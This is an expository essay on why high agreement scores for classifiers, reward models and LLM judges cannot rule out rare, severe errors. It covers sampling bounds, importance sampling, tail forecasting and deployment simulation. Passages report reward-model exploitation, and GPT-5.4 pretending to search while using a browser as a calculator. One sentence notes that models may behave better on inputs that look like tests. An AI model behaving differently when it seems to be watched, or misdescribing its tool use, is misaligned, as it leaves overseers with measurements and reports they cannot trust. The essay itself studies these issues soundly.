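# Why average agreement with human judgement does not rule out rare, severe errors in learned models

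## What does an agreement score measure?

Many machine-learning systems make judgements in place of people. An image classifier names the object in a photograph, a content filter decides whether a message breaks the rules, and a chatbot decides whether to refuse a request. Developers collect examples that people have already judged and adjust a model until its outputs match those judgements, rather than writing the rules by hand. The result is a learned function, a model whose behaviour comes from fitting to data.

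Developers usually check how well a model has been fitted by running it on held-back examples and counting how often its answer matches a person's. The resulting percentage is an average over typical inputs, so a model can score very well and still fail badly on particular inputs. This matters wherever a single failure would do serious harm or someone has a reason to look for one.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Write $f$ for the learned function, $h$ for the human judgement that it should reproduce, and $D$ for the test distribution, the source from which the test inputs come. Draw $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $D$. The agreement score is

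$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=h(x_i)],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if model and person match and 0 if they don't. (Where judgements are grades, researchers often report a correlation instead.) The error set $E=\{x : f(x)\neq h(x)\}$ contains every input on which the two differ, whether or not anyone has ever tried it. The failure rate is the probability that an input from a stated distribution falls in $E$, and $1-\hat A$ estimates it for $D$. The same model, with the same error set, can have one failure rate on holiday photographs and quite another on security footage.

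Most agreement scores come from static evaluation, where testers fix the inputs in advance rather than adapting them to the model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for instance, is a collection of human-written prompts with known better and worse answers, including 183 items on mathematics and 160 on following precise instructions. Testers give every model the same items, which makes comparison easy.

### Three scores in use

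The best-known agreement score in computer vision is accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that EVA-02, a strong image classifier, gives the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 validation images that contain an object from any of the categories.

Reward models are scored slightly differently. A reward model assigns a number to a chatbot's response, and developers use that number to train the chatbot. People find it easier to compare two responses than to put a number on one, so $h$ is a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt, and the model agrees if it gives the chosen response the higher number. The resulting score is called pairwise accuracy. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines the underlying quantity as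 a probability of agreement under a stated distribution of pairs. Random guessing gets 50%. The best model trained in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reaches 97.8% on RewardBench, the predecessor of the test above, and 79.8% on a benchmark of real users' preferences. *DualEval* (2026) reports lower figures for everyday requests. On 376 general prompts from a chatbot arena, where people vote between two answers, a proprietary reward model picked the human winner 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%. Those 376 pairs exclude ties, so even this test is slightly more clear-cut than real use. The score also depends on the scoring rule. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports a stricter best-of-N accuracy, which counts a model as correct only if it ranks the preferred response above all the alternatives.

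The third kind of learned function is an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each labelled 30 chatbot responses for whether they broke a given rule. The LLM judge matched the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, while annotators who shared items matched each other in 88.9% of 90. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of agreement on two of its tasks, counting a judge as agreeing with physicians if its score fell within one point of theirs on a scale from 0 to 5.

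### The average and the worst case

None of these scores contains any information about how bad the disagreements are. Let $c(x)$ be the harm that follows if the model errs on $x$, and let $X$ be the set of all inputs that anyone could submit. The average harm and the worst case are then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in E]\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\in X}\; c(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in E].$$

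$D$ appears in the average and is absent from the worst case. An input counts towards the maximum however improbable it is.

Suppose two content filters, A and B, screen a large messaging service, and each disagrees with human moderators on about one message in a thousand. A's mistakes are scattered and mild, such as blocking a joke or a recipe. B makes the same mistakes, but it also passes every message that contains a certain odd string of characters, whatever else the message contains. In ordinary traffic, a dangerous message with that string turns up once in a billion messages. A's true agreement is therefore 99.9% and B's is 99.8999999%. On a test of 10,000 messages, each filter will make about ten mistakes, and the chance that the test includes a message on which they differ is about 1 in 100,000.

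Weighting mistakes by harm helps only when the sample already contains the harmful error. If a mild mistake counts as 1 and a dangerous message let through counts as 1,000,000, the true averages are 0.001 per message for A and 0.002 for B, and the worst cases are 1 and 1,000,000. But the tester has only a sample, and in all but one sample in 100,000 no dangerous message gets through, so the large weight is multiplied by zero.

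*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes an LLM judge that had to decide whether models described their own methods faithfully. The judge agreed with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses, or 97%, but it labelled every response faithful and so missed all three inaccurate descriptions in the sample. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, exposes this kind of failure because it is zero for any judge that always gives the same answer. Buckley and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained a grading model without balancing high and low scores in its training data. Its accuracy on one task stayed about the same, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the model had shifted towards the most common grades. Kappa still depends on the sample and would not distinguish filter A from filter B.

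### Why a test misses a failure

There are three different reasons why a test might miss something like B's odd string, and they call for different remedies.

The failure may be too rare to appear in the sample. If so, a larger sample from the same source would eventually contain it, but the sample size needed grows quickly as the failure gets rarer.

A model may also be used on different inputs from those it was tested on. Its error set is the same, but more of the inputs fall in it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) studied RewardBench's mathematics items, where the correct solution always presented its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong one always put it under a plain heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one reward model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original score evidently came from recognizing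 the box. Another reward model in the comparison by Liu and colleagues scores 95.1% on RewardBench but only 64.2% on real users' preferences. The same effect occurs with images. Under corrected labels, EVA-02 classifies 91.4% of whole photographs correctly, but only 58% of tight crops around single objects. Some of that drop occurs because the crops are smaller and harder to classify, since accuracy is 78% on a subset of the objects when more of the background is left in. Sampling from actual use would expose failures of this kind, if the testers know what actual use will be.

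The remaining possibility is search, which is any process that chooses inputs by how the model responds to them. A person can search by trying one phrasing after another. An algorithm can search by following the model's gradients to an adversarial example, an input that the model gets wrong although a person would judge it easily. Training a chatbot to score highly on a reward model is also a search, even if nobody intends it as an attack. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find poor responses that leading reward models would score highly, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the responses it found had no punctuation, or had random text in the middle.

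Search differs from an ordinary change of use because the inputs now depend on $f$. Someone who discovers B's string can put it in every message, and B's failure rate on that person's dangerous messages rises from almost zero to 100%. Testers can't fix this by sampling more carefully, because there was no settled distribution to sample from before the searcher had access to the model. Wu and colleagues designed their edits by hand without reference to any particular model, so those edits are not search in this sense. They expect that edits aimed at a specific model would do more damage.

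### When the human judgement is itself noisy

So far $h$ has been a single function with a right answer for every input, but real raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used set of chatbot preferences. It also found that annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of the examples in another set, MultiPref. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks for judging software and found that, on every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus among the raters.

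Errors in the human labels can hide a model's rare errors. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that 10% of the human labels are wrong at random, and that the test has 10,000 items. A perfect model will disagree with about 1,000 labels, give or take 30 by chance. A model that errs on one input in a thousand will disagree with about 1,008. That difference is smaller than the chance variation, and to find the model's real errors somebody would have to check about a thousand disagreements by hand.

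Correcting the labels in a test set can change which answers count as errors while barely changing the score. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set, judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and found several valid labels for a third of the images. EVA-02's accuracy rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. But the study's breakdown implies that at least 1,370 of the model's answers originally counted as correct matched labels that the new annotators rejected, while about 1,400 of those originally counted as errors were right.

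When a reward model disagrees with a human label, it is harder to tell which is wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that matched the human choice on 74% of pairs. A separate language model labelled the same pairs. It agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs the reward model got right both before and after training on those preferences, but on only 34% of the pairs it got wrong both times. Some of the 26% disagreement is therefore probably due to ambiguity or noise in the labels, although the two models could also share a bias.

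Buckley and colleagues treat agreement between physicians as a ceiling on what a judge can reach, but a judge can exceed it. On one of their tasks, the best judge agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. This can happen even if the judge is no better than the physicians, as He and colleagues explain, because the judge is compared with a pooled human label, which smooths out individual quirks, while the human figure compares one individual rater with another. When they compared each human rater with the pooled ratings of the others, the best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline on all three benchmarks.

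An agreement score also depends on which humans supply $h$. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 news summaries with one LLM judge and compared its scores with two panels' ratings of the same summaries. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the panel's, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. They were apparently rating something different from what the experts rated, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its agreement with the crowdworkers near zero.

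However, rater noise does not explain every failure. In MultiPref, annotators agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of examples, far more often than they did about helpfulness. Few moderators would dispute that the dangerous messages filter B lets through should be blocked.

### What the score does establish

If the test inputs are a fair sample from $D$ and the raters are the right ones, the agreement score is an unbiased estimate of expected performance on further inputs from $D$. For many purposes, that is what people need. A photo library that mislabels one picture in a hundred is still good, and an organisation choosing between two classifiers for its library should generally choose the one that scores higher on pictures like its own.

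Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron on a small number of physicians' scores. It agreed with physicians on 92% of responses to one set of difficult diagnostic cases. They then used it to regrade five published studies, and it reproduced the headline findings of all five, such as which of two groups of doctors and models had done better. Those findings are averages over many responses, so occasional odd grades had little effect on them. Buckley and colleagues warn that the small training sets may not cover unusual cases under the grading rules well. A hospital that used PrecepTron to approve individual treatment plans would be relying on its verdict in those cases.

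## How rare a failure can testing detect or estimate?

The size of a test limits how rare a failure it can reveal. This limit is easiest to calculate when the test finds no failures. Suppose a developer runs a content filter on $n$ independent inputs drawn from the test distribution $D$ and sees no failures. The failure rate $p$ may be zero, or it may be so small that the sample happened to contain none.

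### The rule of three

Each input has a probability of $1-p$ of causing no failure, so the probability that all $n$ cause none is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a clean test unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that they can't rule out solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.0.$$

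For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. This is called the rule of three. After $n$ tests with no failures, the failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 (0.3%) | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

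The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above $3/n$ would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since a model that never fails would get the same bound. Any failure found in the test raises the bound, to about $4.7/n$ for a single failure.

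The rule also works for models that make mistakes, provided the tester counts only the failures of interest. If a chatbot disagrees with human raters on 50 of 1,000 prompts and none of the 50 answers is dangerous, the tester can put the rate of dangerous answers below 0.3%. Many test sets have fewer than 1,000 items. RewardBench 2, for example, has 183 mathematics items, and a perfect score on them would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.6%, even if the items were a random sample of real use.

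Ruling out severe failures can require very large tests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that thinks one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release its self-driving car only if the accident rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, and they say that testing this would take at least 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is that low requires 300 million miles without an accident.

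### From the test to deployment

A failure that is too rare for the test may still be common in use, because a deployed model meets far more inputs. If a model handles $N$ inputs with failure rate $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$, and the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million uses is one, and the probability of at least one failure is 63%. These figures differ because some batches of a million uses contain several failures and 37% contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people now query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, the same failure rate would produce about a thousand failures a day.

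Together, the two formulas show that a clean test guarantees little about later use. At a failure rate of $3/n$, the probability of no failures in $n$ inputs is 5%, whether those inputs come before release or after it. So a clean test on a million inputs cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate at which the next million uses would have a 95% chance of containing a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in the model's $N$ lifetime uses is below 5%, the developer has to show that $p$ is below about $0.05/N$, which takes about $58N$ test inputs with no failures.

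That calculation uses the highest failure rate consistent with the test results. If a tester instead starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, then after $n$ clean tests the probability of $N$ further clean uses is $(n+1)/(n+N+1)$. This is about one half when $N = n$. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of a million clean uses is about 1 in 1,000. A tester who started with a more favourable view of the model would calculate a higher probability, but that result would depend mostly on the initial view.

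### The same limit in aircraft software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem in conventional software. It considers a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software doesn't wear out, so any fault is there from the start. But the inputs that trigger the fault arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside and the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ applies. A program that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

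*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why regulators want a requirement about this strict. If one critical system fails catastrophically once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing the faults found in testing makes a program more reliable, but the remaining faults can take too long to find. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds frequent faults first,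 so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time again. The same difficulty arises when a developer retrains a language model to remove a failure, because the earlier failure-free operation was observed in the old version.

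Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that are used rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. The limit therefore depends on the ratio of tests to uses, and a learned function that makes a few hundred decisions a year might be testable in this way. However, somebody has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. With a learned function, the right answer is a human judgement, so checking usually takes longer than running the function.

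### Sampling where failures are likely

With random sampling, most tests go to inputs that are unlikely to cause failures. A tester with some idea of which inputs are likely to cause failures can do much better with importance sampling, which means testing those inputs more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose one message in 10,000 on a messaging service mixes two alphabets, and a filter fails on 1% of those messages and no others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about one mixed-alphabet message and almost certainly no failure.

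Suppose the tester fills half of a 10,000-message sample with mixed-alphabet messages. About 50 of those 5,000 messages will cause a failure. The raw rate of 50 in 10,000 is much too high, because mixed-alphabet messages are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic. The tester therefore counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 50 failures add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 messages gives one in a million, which is the true rate. Random sampling would need about 50 million messages to collect 50 failures.

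In general, the tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution $Q$ instead of $D$ and weights each failure by how much more or less likely the input is under $D$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\in E],\qquad x_i\sim Q.$$

The average of $\hat p$ over many repetitions is exactly $p$, as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under $D$. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the filter also fails on one ordinary message in 100,000, which the tester didn't suspect, so the true failure rate is 11 in a million. The 5,000 ordinary messages in the sample contain no failure 95% of the time, and the estimate then stays at about one in a million, about one eleventh of the true rate. In the other 5% of cases, one ordinary failure, with a weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 200 in a million, which is high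 enough to bring the average over many repetitions up to the true rate.

So the method needs a good guess about where failures occur. Uesato and colleagues got theirs from earlier versions of the system under test. They had trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and the finished version fell in about one of every 110,000 random episodes. It had fallen far more often earlier in training, and they used those falls to train a second network that predicts the chance of a fall from the humanoid's starting position. To find a fall by the finished version, they drew many starting positions, ran only the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. This took a median of 33 episodes across five trained humanoids. Replaying starting positions that had led to falls during training took a median of 10,000. Random testing takes about 330,000 episodes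 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, more than the 300,000 that the humanoid needed to learn to stand.

Finding one fall quickly doesn't show how often falls happen. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues drew random starting positions, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the falls to correct for this selection. If the predictor is accurate, the square root gives the most precise estimate because it selects dangerous positions more often while keeping moderately risky ones in the sample. An inaccurate predictor makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as every position has some chance of being kept. The approach relies on the finished system failing in ways related to the failures of its weaker predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the failures were entirely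 different.

### Rare answers to the same request

A language model's failure can also be rare on a single input, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. A chatbot might refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. A test that includes the request only once will probably miss this failure.

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without any jailbreak. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness, and a separate model graded all of them for harm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single-answer test, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, also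 started at 1.6% but rose to 63.9%, a difference between the two that the single-answer test did not show. The most resistant model went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of the increase may come from the switch to random word choice and some from the grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request. A model that never gave a harmful answer could therefore appear to fail on most of the requests. Angell and colleagues accept that grading models make errors but don't adjust these counts for those errors.

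Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a harmful answer without collecting 10,000 answers to every request. It samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the copy. The copy has to stay fairly close to the original, or it will mostly produce answers that the original would almost never give. In experiments, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In some cases 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples without a harmful answer would only have put the probability below 0.6%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model.

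### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling estimates the risk of failures that the tester can reach. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that haven't appeared in the test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A thousand queries may all get refusals even though one had a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-thousand chance. The forecast depends on how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

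The method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the upper end follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, they set $S$ to $1/n$, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

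Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 scores above −2.6 and the top query scores −2.0. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 1,600, so the tester has probably seen no harmful answer. The score rises by 0.6 with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the line predicts a score of −1.4 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −0.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. Those scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.7% and 11%, and a persistent user could exploit a query with an 11% chance of success.

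Jones and colleagues used small sets of queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in larger sets. The queries were machine-written and asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the test sizes and models they tried. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the misses must often have been large. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure the developer. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten.

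For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half. All of their forecasts were for numbers of queries that they could also test directly. A forecast for a billion queries would have to extrapolate much further, and nobody could check it before release.

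### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to express it as a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. They looked for runaway responses of 20,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), which waste a lot of computing power.

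With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap then made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses and kept only changes that stayed above 878 tokens. In the new group, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens. A further round raised the threshold to 8,118. Among the prompts that passed this threshold, about a third led to responses of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimate is the product of these fractions:

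$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335\approx 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The procedure used 3,700 prompts. A random sample of that size would have contained about one runaway response, which is too few for a useful estimate.

In four comparisons with direct sampling on open models, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the margin of error. But those failures were common enough to measure both ways, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer ones. A random-number procedure builds each prompt by picking 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, so the prompts are unlike anything a person would write. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. The 1.3% estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 therefore applies only to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in deployment.

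Researchers can properly test these estimators only where they know the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2025) built such a test for small language models, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The task is to estimate how often an input from a known distribution will make the model choose one particular token. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated the probability as zero even though the token does occur. A second method from Wu and Hilton avoids these zeros by splitting the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$. But this method treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate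 the probability of the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages, like RareTrap, but on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. It was less biased than the recombination method in two of the three models they tried. They still conclude that overestimating can be preferable when missing a real failure is far worse than a false alarm. That seems right for severe failures, where an estimate of zero is the worst possible error and can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

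### Replaying real conversations

The best way to make a test resemble real use is to take its inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying information, and cuts off the last response. The new model writes its own response, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools. After release, the company measures how often each kind occurs in real traffic and compares that with the rate in the test. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

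According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

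Although the typical forecast error is small, some errors are large. The forecast rate at which GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search was 1.7 in 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to mismatches between the simulation and the real service. They suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from the set-up that serves users, a problem they have since addressed. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially.

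This method is still limited by sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, that is the upper bound on the failure rate when about 600,000 messages contain no failures. Detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed in advance is harder, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, an audit of about 700,000 messages could reliably detect only new kinds that occur at least 2.86 times in 100,000 messages. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%. They recommend other methods for risks of this kind, such as deliberately trying to provoke failures.

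### When the estimates go wrong

A failure rate measured in testing applies in use only to the extent that the two input distributions are similar. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times as high. If $k$ is 10, the same assurance therefore requires ten times as many tests. Changes in what ordinary users ask may leave $k$ fairly small, but an attacker can make it very large. With filter B from the earlier example, an attacker who puts the odd string in every message raises $k$ to a billion.

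Even slight changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B went from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. Ten thousand answers to the original wording would probably have contained nothing harmful, and they would have been a poor guide to what happened when somebody phrased the question differently. (The lower of the two estimates is also too small for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.)

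The methods that go beyond direct sampling also depend on continuity. Jones and colleagues assume that the straight line continues past the last query they tested. RareTrap works only if long responses lead towards longer ones, and the method of Uesato and colleagues works only if early falls resemble later ones. Filter B's fault has no such warning signs. The filter blocks a dangerous message without the string and probably blocks one with most of the string, and neither result suggests that the complete string will get a message through. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection for conventional software, where failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress. How often learned functions have faults like filter B's is an empirical question. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues suggest that many failures do have warning signs,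 at least among queries written by the same model for the same purpose.

The grader can flag harmless answers or miss real failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, about 99% of its flags will be false and the measured rate will be about a hundred times too high. People can correct this by checking the flagged answers. Missed failures are harder to correct, because nobody checks the answers that passed. If the grader recognises only a fraction $s$ of failures, the rule-of-three bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so missing half of them doubles the bound. If the grader cannot recognise one kind of failure, testing provides no bound on that kind at any sample size.

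A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Replaying real conversations seems to reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all items from conventional test sets.

### Failure rate and difficulty of search

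Suppose that none of this goes wrong, and a tester knows that a model's failure rate is exactly one in a billion. Deliberately causing a failure could still be very hard or very easy. If the failing inputs are scattered without a pattern, someone searching for one can do no better than random guessing and will need about a billion attempts. If they all share a phrase that the searcher can discover piece by piece, a few dozen attempts may be enough. The tester also can't tell from the failure rate how close the nearest failing input is to an ordinary one.

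Uesato and colleagues' experiments show that one failure can be much rarer than another without being proportionally harder to find. Besides the humanoid, they tested a simulated racing car, which took a median of 1,000 random episodes to crash. The humanoid's falls were about 110 times rarer. When the predictor chose the starting conditions, the median search took 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid, less than seven times as many. The speed of the search depended on how useful earlier failures were for predicting later ones, which a failure rate does not measure.

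## How can failures be rare and still lie close to almost every input?

An ordinary input can be very close to an error even when errors are very rare. Filter B almost never lets a dangerous message through in ordinary traffic, but any dangerous message would get through with the addition of a short string.

Distance is easiest to define for inputs that consist of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, so it corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The two quantities to compare are then

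$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in E]\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(E)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in E}\lVert x-x'\rVert\Big],$$

where $p$ is the failure rate and $d(E)$ is the average distance from a random input to its nearest error. In everyday space, a set can be small and still be near everything if it spreads out thinly, as roads cover little of a country but run past most of its houses. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a small set can be near almost everything even if it is all in one place.

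### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The model had to decide which sphere each point came from. The right answer depends only on the distance from the centre, so there are no ambiguous cases or noisy labels.

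A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 1.5 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors by moving a random point in small steps that increased the model's loss, the numerical penalty that training is meant to reduce. After each step, they returned the point to its original sphere. Every resulting point was therefore a valid input with the same correct answer as the starting point, and random sampling was as likely to produce it as any other point on that sphere.

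The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The outer sphere is farther away, at 0.3, and other random inputs are much farther. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

Two-dimensional slices through the space showed how a random test could miss these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary ran between the two circles where the slice cut the spheres, but in a slice along two directions found by the search, the network assigned the entire outer circle to the inner sphere.

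In experiments with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors, although it may have missed some. With 100 dimensions, it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7.

### Why a small error set has to be close

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. If there are 500 coordinates, the average square is 1/500, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. If we call any one direction north, a random point's northward coordinate will almost certainly be close to zero, so the point will be close to the equator. In three dimensions, the band within 0.1 of the equator makes up 10% of the sphere's surface. In 500 dimensions it makes up about 97%.

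This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the points lie close to any set that contains at least half of them. On a high-dimensional sphere, the northern hemisphere contains half the points, and nearly all the others are just south of the equator.

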